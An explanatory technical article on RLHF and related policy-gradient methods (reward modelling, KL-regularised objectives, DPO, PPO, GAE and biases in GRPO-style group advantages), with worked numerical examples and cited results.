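# Policy gradient methods for aligning language models from preferences, beyond standard RLHF

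## How does a policy gradient train a language model on preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each new response a score. A policy gradient method then normally uses these scores to train the language model. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever picks the actions. Here, it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A policy gradient method samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score better than expected.

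The standard RLHF recipe dates from 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a policy gradient method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already combined most of the parts on the smaller GPT-2. By 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence called post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a program to check answers instead of human preferences. For training on preferences, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and policy gradient methods that omit one of PPO's networks, such as GRPO, are now used alongside the 2022 recipe.

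### From comparisons to a reward

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then started from the resulting model, and a frozen copy of it served as the reference policy. Training penalised the model for moving away from this reference policy.

The next step uses preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response a person preferred. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new date. The rejected one advises the student to claim to be busy and leave the professor to deal with it. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people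 struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such scores on synthetic tasks.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. RLHF almost always uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

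Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either response. The probability of preferring the higher-reward response is 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each response's reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the logistic formula follows exactly.

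The model therefore allows for disagreement between labellers, which helps show how large the gap in score between two responses is. If every labeller always chose the polite answer, the data would put no upper limit on how much better it is. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs had the same gap and labellers erred independently, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6. The model also assumes that one number per response can account for all the choices, which fails if labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

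Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ so that the observed choices are as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The reward model is trained by logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model orders correctly with a reward gap of 2, and 2.13 for a pair that it orders incorrectly with the same gap.

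Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs from one prompt. When they shuffled those pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted in one pass because each response appeared in several separate updates. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one batch element prevented this. To test how well the reward model generalises to new people, they trained it on four groups of labellers and predicted the choices of a fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for the training groups and 69.6% for the held-out group. The reward model predicts a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would.

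The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, even if the amount varies between prompts, so comparisons cannot fix the zero point. Zeng and colleagues note that setting the reward of one reference response makes the reward unique. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

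### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

Training could now simply maximise the expected reward. Ziegler and colleagues, who used a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward in one experiment, point out that doing so without a constraint would lead to incoherent text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

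The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy, and it stops the policy from moving to text on which the reward model was not trained. In their story-continuation tasks, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

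This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and write the objective as a single sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total $Z$ makes it one:

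$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back gives $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so $J$ is largest at $\pi^*$, where it equals $\beta\log Z$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

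Suppose the model has three possible replies to the student: a curt one, a plain one and a polite one. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The reweighted values are 0.5, $0.3e \approx 0.815$ and $0.2e^2 \approx 1.478$. Dividing them by their sum, $Z \approx 2.793$, gives optimal probabilities of about 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

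The curt reply keeps nearly a fifth of the probability, although it is the worst of the three, because the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. A policy that always gave the polite reply would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, for a total of 0.39. That is below both the optimum of 1.027 and the 0.7 that the untrained reference policy scores. The optimal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives the polite reply more than 99.9% of the time, while with $\beta = 10$ the probabilities barely move from the reference, to 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model.

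Training is still necessary even though the optimal policy has a formula, because nobody can compute $Z$, a sum over every possible response, for a real model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round $Z$ by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

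$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. For any trained model $\pi$, it is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which takes two probability look-ups to compute. In the example, the optimal policy has implicit rewards of $-1.027$, $-0.027$ and $0.973$. Each is the true reward minus $\log Z = 1.027$, so the gaps of 1 are preserved but the zero point, which the comparisons never contained, is not. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every Bradley–Terry reward differs from some model's implicit reward only by such a function.

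DPO follows in one step. Put the implicit reward into the reward-model loss in place of $r$, and $\log Z(x)$ cancels, since both responses share a prompt:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising this loss trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. Each pair pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the other down, weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. This weight is larger when the implicit reward $\hat r$ ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving it out could make the model degenerate.

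With enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, DPO has the same optimum, $\pi^*$, as the KL-regularised objective, though real datasets and networks don't perfectly satisfy either condition. In the example with three replies, the polite reply's implicit reward at $\pi^*$ exceeds the curt one's by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88.1% of labels on that pair favour the polite reply, and each pushes the policy towards it with strength 0.119. The other 11.9% push the opposite way with strength 0.881. Multiplying each share by its strength gives equal totals, so the pushes cancel.

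### The policy gradient

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. A policy gradient method learns from whatever the policy currently produces, and this creates a difficulty: the parameters affect the reward only through which response comes out, and sampling a word is not an operation one can differentiate. The way past it is an identity from elementary calculus. Since the derivative of $\log u$ is $1/u$ times the derivative of $u$, any probability satisfies $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. For one prompt, with $\theta$ for the parameters,

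$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so a batch of samples can estimate it. It uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so a person or a test program could also supply the reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which standard deep-learning software can differentiate. This basic form of the method is called REINFORCE.

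With a KL penalty, $\pi_\theta$ appears inside the score as well as in the sampling, but this second dependence adds nothing to the gradient. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show this using the product rule in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The extra term is $-\beta\sum_y \pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = -\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. We can therefore replace $r(y)$ with the penalised reward $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ and treat it as a plain number when differentiating.

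The same fact justifies baselines. A baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from the reward before the update, and its contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

So subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, whatever the baseline's value. The proof's only condition is that $b$ must be the same for every $y$, which lets it come out of the sum in the first equality. If the baseline depends on the sampled response, it stays inside the sum and the terms may not cancel. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves the version for sequences of actions. For text, this means the baseline for a token may depend on the prompt and every earlier token, but not on that token itself.

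The natural baseline is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Subtracting it gives the advantage, $A(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y')]$, which measures how much better a response is than the policy's average response to that prompt. In the example, the reference policy's mean reward is $0.3\times1 + 0.2\times2 = 0.7$, and the advantages are $-0.7$, $0.3$ and $1.3$.

Suppose the policy's parameters are three logits, one per reply, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The derivative of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to the logit of reply $i$ is $1-\pi_i$ if $y$ is reply $i$, and $-\pi_i$ otherwise. Weighting this derivative by each reply's advantage and averaging over the policy's replies gives a gradient of $\pi_i A_i$ on each logit.

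| | Curt | Plain | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Advantage at the start | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Gradient on the logit at the start | −0.35 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Probability at the regularised optimum | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Implicit reward at the optimum | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

The polite reply has more than four times the plain reply's advantage but less than three times its gradient. The difference comes from the factor $\pi_i$, since the policy has fewer chances to learn from a response it seldom gives.

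A step of size 1 along this gradient moves the probabilities to 0.375, 0.349 and 0.276 and raises the objective from 0.70 to 0.87. The KL penalty then takes effect, and the penalised rewards become 0.29, 0.85 and 1.68. The plain reply's advantage is now slightly negative because its probability is above its optimal value of 0.292. Later steps lower that probability. At the optimum all three penalised rewards equal 1.027, so every advantage is zero and the updates stop.

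Those gradients are exact, but training has to estimate them from samples, and a good baseline reduces the variance of the estimate. Suppose we estimate the gradient for all three logits from a single sampled reply. With no baseline, the curt reply contributes nothing because its reward is 0, even though it comes up half the time, and the total variance of the estimate is about 0.82. Subtracting 0.7 from the reward cuts the variance to 0.25. Subtracting 10 would also give the right answer on average, but the variance would exceed 50, so the choice of baseline matters in practice.

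### PPO, step by step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017), and RLHF uses it with few changes. PPO extends the gradient above with a learned baseline that varies from token to token and a way to make several updates from one batch of samples.

Each round starts with the current policy, temporarily frozen as $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, generating responses to a batch of prompts. InstructGPT trained on 256,000 responses in batches of 512, which took about 500 rounds. It had about 31,000 prompts, so each was used roughly eight times, with a new response each time.

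The algorithm then assigns rewards to tokens. As *Back to Basics* (2024) sets out, PPO treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. The reward model scores only complete responses, so its score goes to the last token, the one that ends the response. The KL penalty goes to every token:

$$r_t = -\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

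These per-token rewards sum to the penalised reward over the whole response, so the objective is unchanged, but each token that departs far from the reference policy now receives its own penalty.

Researchers choose $\beta$ by trial and error. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, but lowered it to 0.0325 for larger reward models of 70 billion parameters, which worked better with a weaker penalty. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to keep the KL divergence near a target. Because the penalty's expected value at each token is never negative, longer responses tend to incur a larger total penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could keep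 a model from learning long chains of reasoning. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning now turn the penalty off.

The learned baseline comes from the critic, a network that takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the total reward still to come, usually written $V(s_t)$ for state $s_t$. The critic is typically a language model that outputs a single number, and Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs from the reward model. It trains alongside the policy on a squared-error loss, and the simplest target is the sum of the token rewards that actually followed.

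With a critic in place there is more than one way to estimate a token's advantage. One can compare the reward that eventually arrived with what the critic predicted beforehand. Or one can look only one token ahead and ask how much the critic's prediction rose when that token appeared. The second quantity is the temporal-difference residual,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. RLHF normally sets it to 1, meaning no discount. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed in the 2015 paper, blends the two estimates with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

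$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

When $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step residual remains. When $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate value predictions cancel, leaving the total reward from step $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$.

Suppose the polite reply has three tokens and training has just begun, so the KL penalties are zero. The critic predicts 0.7, the policy's mean reward, before the first token, then 1.0 after the first token and 1.5 after the second. The complete reply receives a reward of 2. The residuals are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to the reply's advantage of 1.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the three tokens get advantages of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, they get 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and with $\lambda = 0.95$, about 1.23, 0.98 and 0.5.

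Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.5 after the first token instead of 1.0. At $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage becomes $-0.2$, so training makes the opening of the best reply less likely. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage stays at 1.3 because the wrong prediction cancels out, and at 0.95 it falls only to 1.20. In GAE, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives an unbiased estimate however poor the critic is, but the estimate includes all the randomness of the rest of the response. Lower values reduce that noise but add bias from the critic's errors. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because more samples reduce noise, while training with a biased gradient can converge to a bad solution even with unlimited data.

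The last component is the clipped ratio. Sampling from a large model is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the samples no longer come from the policy under training. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it limits how far that ratio can earn credit:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}, \qquad L_t = \min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

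Training maximises the average of $L_t$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value in InstructGPT, the term for a token with advantage 1.3 grows as the token becomes more probable, until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the term stays at 1.56, so its gradient is zero. If the advantage is $-0.7$, the term becomes constant once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If a token with advantage $-0.7$ has a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped value is $-0.91$ and the clipped one is $-0.84$. The minimum is $-0.91$, which still has a gradient that pushes the ratio back down. The clipped objective is thus never higher than the unclipped one, because clipping only removes gains beyond the limits and leaves losses unchanged.

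Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further outside the clip range, but it does not bound the ratio. Every ratio equals 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so the clip cannot restrain that step. In the example, the step of size 1 raised the probability of the polite reply from 0.2 to 0.276, a ratio of 1.38, and PPO would have allowed it. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches and made one pass through them, so in their runs the clip could act from the second minibatch on.

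The 2017 paper's evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best penalty on the distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ averaged 0.74. The average without clipping or a penalty was $-0.39$, but it would have been positive without one task, in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained from scratch. Training a pretrained language model under a KL penalty is quite different, so these results are weak evidence of how much clipping matters there.

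PPO for language models therefore has two restraints. The KL penalty is part of the objective and measures the policy's distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which stays fixed throughout training. The clip compares the policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which changes every round, and serves only to keep the updates sound. Removing the clip would leave the optimum at 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, whereas removing the penalty would move it to the polite reply alone.

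InstructGPT's headline results combine the effects of preference training and demonstrations. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. A fairer test of the preference stage compares the larger InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, and labellers preferred InstructGPT in 73.4% of those comparisons. However, PPO made the models worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising $\beta$ a hundredfold did not fix this in experiments on the smallest model. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into PPO mostly did, and the released recipe includes them.

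Wang and colleagues also count four models that must be held in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. The reference policy and the reward model only run forward passes, but the critic must also be trained, and its errors bias the policy's gradient whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. Methods such as GRPO therefore drop the critic and take the baseline from other responses to the same prompt.

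## Are advantages computed from a group of responses biased?

REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* recommends for RLHF, replaces the critic by comparing each response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses in a group sampled for the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics, uses the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and mean $\bar r$,

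$$\hat A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j, \qquad \hat A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. A critic can assign 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5 to the three tokens of the polite reply, whereas RLOO assigns one number to all three. A shared advantage is somewhat less precise, but a group baseline has no network whose errors could distort the gradient.

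Suppose the reference policy from the earlier example answers the student four times, and two of the replies are curt, one is plain, and one is polite.

| | Curt | Curt | Plain | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| True advantage | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| RLOO | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Group mean subtracted | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| GRPO | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 1.51 |

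None of the estimates matches the true advantages, because four samples estimate the policy's mean reward only roughly. Errors that average out over many groups are noise, and any error that remains is bias. For training, the bias that matters is bias in the gradient. Several recent papers call group-relative advantages biased, but they mean quite different things by the term, and some of the effects are harmless.

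### Including a response in its own baseline

A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the response it is subtracted from. RLOO meets this condition because the other responses are independent draws, so its gradient is unbiased for any group of two or more. (The argument assumes that a response's reward does not depend on the rest of the group, which fails if the reward is a win rate within it.) GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward, which looks like a violation. But the group mean is $r_i/G$ plus $(G-1)/G$ times the mean of the others, so

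$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\right)$$

Each entry in the table's fourth row is three quarters of the RLOO entry above it. The average gradient shrinks by the same factor but keeps its direction. The factor is 0.5 for pairs, 0.875 for groups of eight and 0.984 for groups of 64. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) lists GRPO without the standard deviation as proportional to an unbiased estimate. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for the smaller gradient. Adam-type optimisers already largely cancel a constant factor, because they divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

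The one small exception is the KL penalty, which GRPO adds to the loss as a separate term that the factor does not scale. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, training with groups of eight is therefore equivalent to using a $\beta$ one seventh larger.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division does change what the policy learns. The effect is easiest to see with a pass/fail reward, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If the policy's success rate on a prompt is $p$, the expected reward is also $p$, and its gradient is $\nabla p$.

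Any rule that computes advantages from the group's rewards alone treats all passing responses in a group alike, and all failing ones. Let $a_1$ be the average advantage of a passing response over many groups, and $a_0$ that of a failing one. The identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\nabla\log\pi$ gives the average gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = a_1\nabla p + a_0\nabla(1-p) = (a_1 - a_0)\,\nabla p$$

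So on a single prompt all such rules push in the same direction on average. They differ only in the weight $w(p) = a_1 - a_0$ they give to prompts of different difficulty. Subtracting the group mean gives $w = (G-1)/G$ for every prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the weight depend on $p$. In a large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big]$$

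GRPO on pass/fail rewards therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average success rate. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, credit this result to Davis and Recht and extend it to training with minibatches and a KL penalty. Raising a prompt's success rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to its term in this average, while raising it from 1% to 11% adds 0.48. Since $\arcsin\sqrt p$ rises with $p$, a policy that could reach 100% on every prompt would do so under either objective. The choice of objective matters when improving on one prompt lowers the success rate on another, or when the KL penalty stops the policy short of the maximum.

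Small groups weaken the effect. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the success rate $p$ falls towards zero, the average normalised advantage of a correct response in a mixed group approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, whereas the large-group formula grows without limit. With eight responses, the exact weight is 1.86 at a success rate of 50%, 2.33 at 10% and 2.61 at 1%, while the large-group formula gives 2, 3.33 and 10.05. A prompt with a 1% success rate therefore gets about 1.4 times the weight of one at 50%, rather than the five times implied by the arcsine.

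*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the extra weight on rare successes can do harm. If a group has $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ incorrect responses, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$. In a group of 16, a lone success gets $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87$, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Subtracting the mean alone would give them 0.94 and 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation roughly doubles the ratio between them. The eight successes in the evenly split group still receive more advantage in total, 8 against 3.87.

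Wang and colleagues are concerned that a rare success may be a lucky guess. On a question with four options, a policy that only guesses will get about four of 16 attempts right. If a policy reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, fewer than a third of its correct responses come from reasoning. Wang and colleagues class 56% of the problems in the MATH training set as having a small set of possible answers, but that figure overstates how easy guessing is, because it includes problems whose answers are integers from −100 to 100, where a random guess succeeds 0.5% of the time. Based on their own success rates for guessing, a random guess would be right on about 1.5% of problems across the whole training set.

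Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage $c$ and every incorrect one $-c\,n^+/n^-$, so that the two sides balance. It cannot tell a guess from a solution either. It only stops a success from counting for more because it was rare. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on MATH and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
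|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.02 |
| PPO | 34.04 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 |
| GRPO | 34.24 |
| RLOO | 34.75 |
| DAPO | 36.27 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 |

SignBalance's lead over GRPO comes almost entirely from the four benchmarks with a small set of possible answers, where it averages 43.1% against GRPO's 38.5%. This fits the guessing explanation. DAPO's result fits it less well, because DAPO is a GRPO variant known mainly for changes to clipping and sampling, yet it reaches 42.8% on the same four benchmarks. RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO are within about half a point of one another in the table, so the choice between them mattered little for a model of this size.

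Bereket and Leskovec found a much clearer failure. They trained models to forecast the probability of an uncertain event, and the reward was the log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Forecasting the true probability maximises this reward on average. In a synthetic test, 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true rate of positive answers, and a minimal policy chose among 99 possible forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99. Under GRPO, the policy learned to forecast 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 0.239 with GRPO, 0.005 with PPO, and 0.002 with either RLOO or GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

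The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 under GRPO and at most 0.040 under the other three methods. Accuracy barely differed, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 0.5, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the group contains forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The trainer scores all three against the same outcome. Their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.118 if the event happens and 0.284 if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies the reward for overconfidence by about 8.5, but the penalty for it by only about 3.5.

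| Forecast | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advantage, mean subtracted | −0.005 | 0.017 | −0.012 |
| Average advantage, also divided by standard deviation | −0.53 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages favor a forecast of 0.8 instead of the honest one. As the policy moves towards higher forecasts, the gap between the two standard deviations grows, which strengthens the push in that direction. PPO-style clipping did not cause this, since Bereket and Leskovec got nearly the same calibration when they varied the clipping threshold in the synthetic test.

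### Dividing by the length

GRPO's original loss also averages over the tokens of each response, which multiplies a response's advantage by one over its length. Unlike the factor $(G-1)/G$, this one differs between responses, so it changes the direction of the gradient. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens and $b$ for a fixed baseline, the update follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r(y)-b}{|y|}\right]$$

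The baseline no longer cancels out, because $b/|y|$ depends on the response. For example, on a pass/fail prompt with a success rate of 20% and $b = 0.2$, a correct response scores 0.008 if it has 100 tokens and 0.0008 if it has 1,000. An incorrect one scores −0.002 at 100 tokens and −0.0002 at 1,000. The objective therefore favours shorter responses among correct ones and longer responses among incorrect ones. On prompts where most sampled responses are wrong, padding can increase the objective.

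In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to Bereket and Leskovec, Liu and colleagues found that dividing by length biased models towards longer outputs. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group's mean reward, so its advantages for a group of $G$ responses are RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. The length effect does not depend on the kind of reward, so it applies equally to scores from a reward model trained on preferences.

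### Groups with mixed rewards

Yang and colleagues argue that the group mean itself leads to underestimated advantages on hard prompts and overestimated ones on easy prompts, so the policy learns too little from hard prompts. Their theorem covers only pass/fail rewards and groups with at least one success and one failure. In other groups, all rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

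The proof is short. Let $R$ be the number of successes among $G$ independent responses, so that the group mean is $\hat p = R/G$. Every response in the group has estimated advantage $r_i - \hat p$ and true advantage $r_i - p$, so the error is $p - \hat p$ for all of them. Over all groups $\hat p$ averages $p$ and the error averages zero. Now leave out the uniform groups. Those with no successes contribute nothing to the average of $\hat p$, and those with only successes contribute $p^G$. Dividing what is left by the probability of a mixed group gives

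$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p\mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p-p^G}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}$$

and subtracting this from $p$ gives the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i - A_i\mid\text{mixed}] = \frac{p(1-p)\left[p^{G-1}-(1-p)^{G-1}\right]}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}$$

Everything outside the square bracket is positive. The bracket is negative for $p < 1/2$, zero at $p = 1/2$ and positive for $p > 1/2$, which proves the theorem. The reason is easiest to see with pairs, since a mixed pair has one success and one failure, so its mean is always 0.5, however hard the prompt is.

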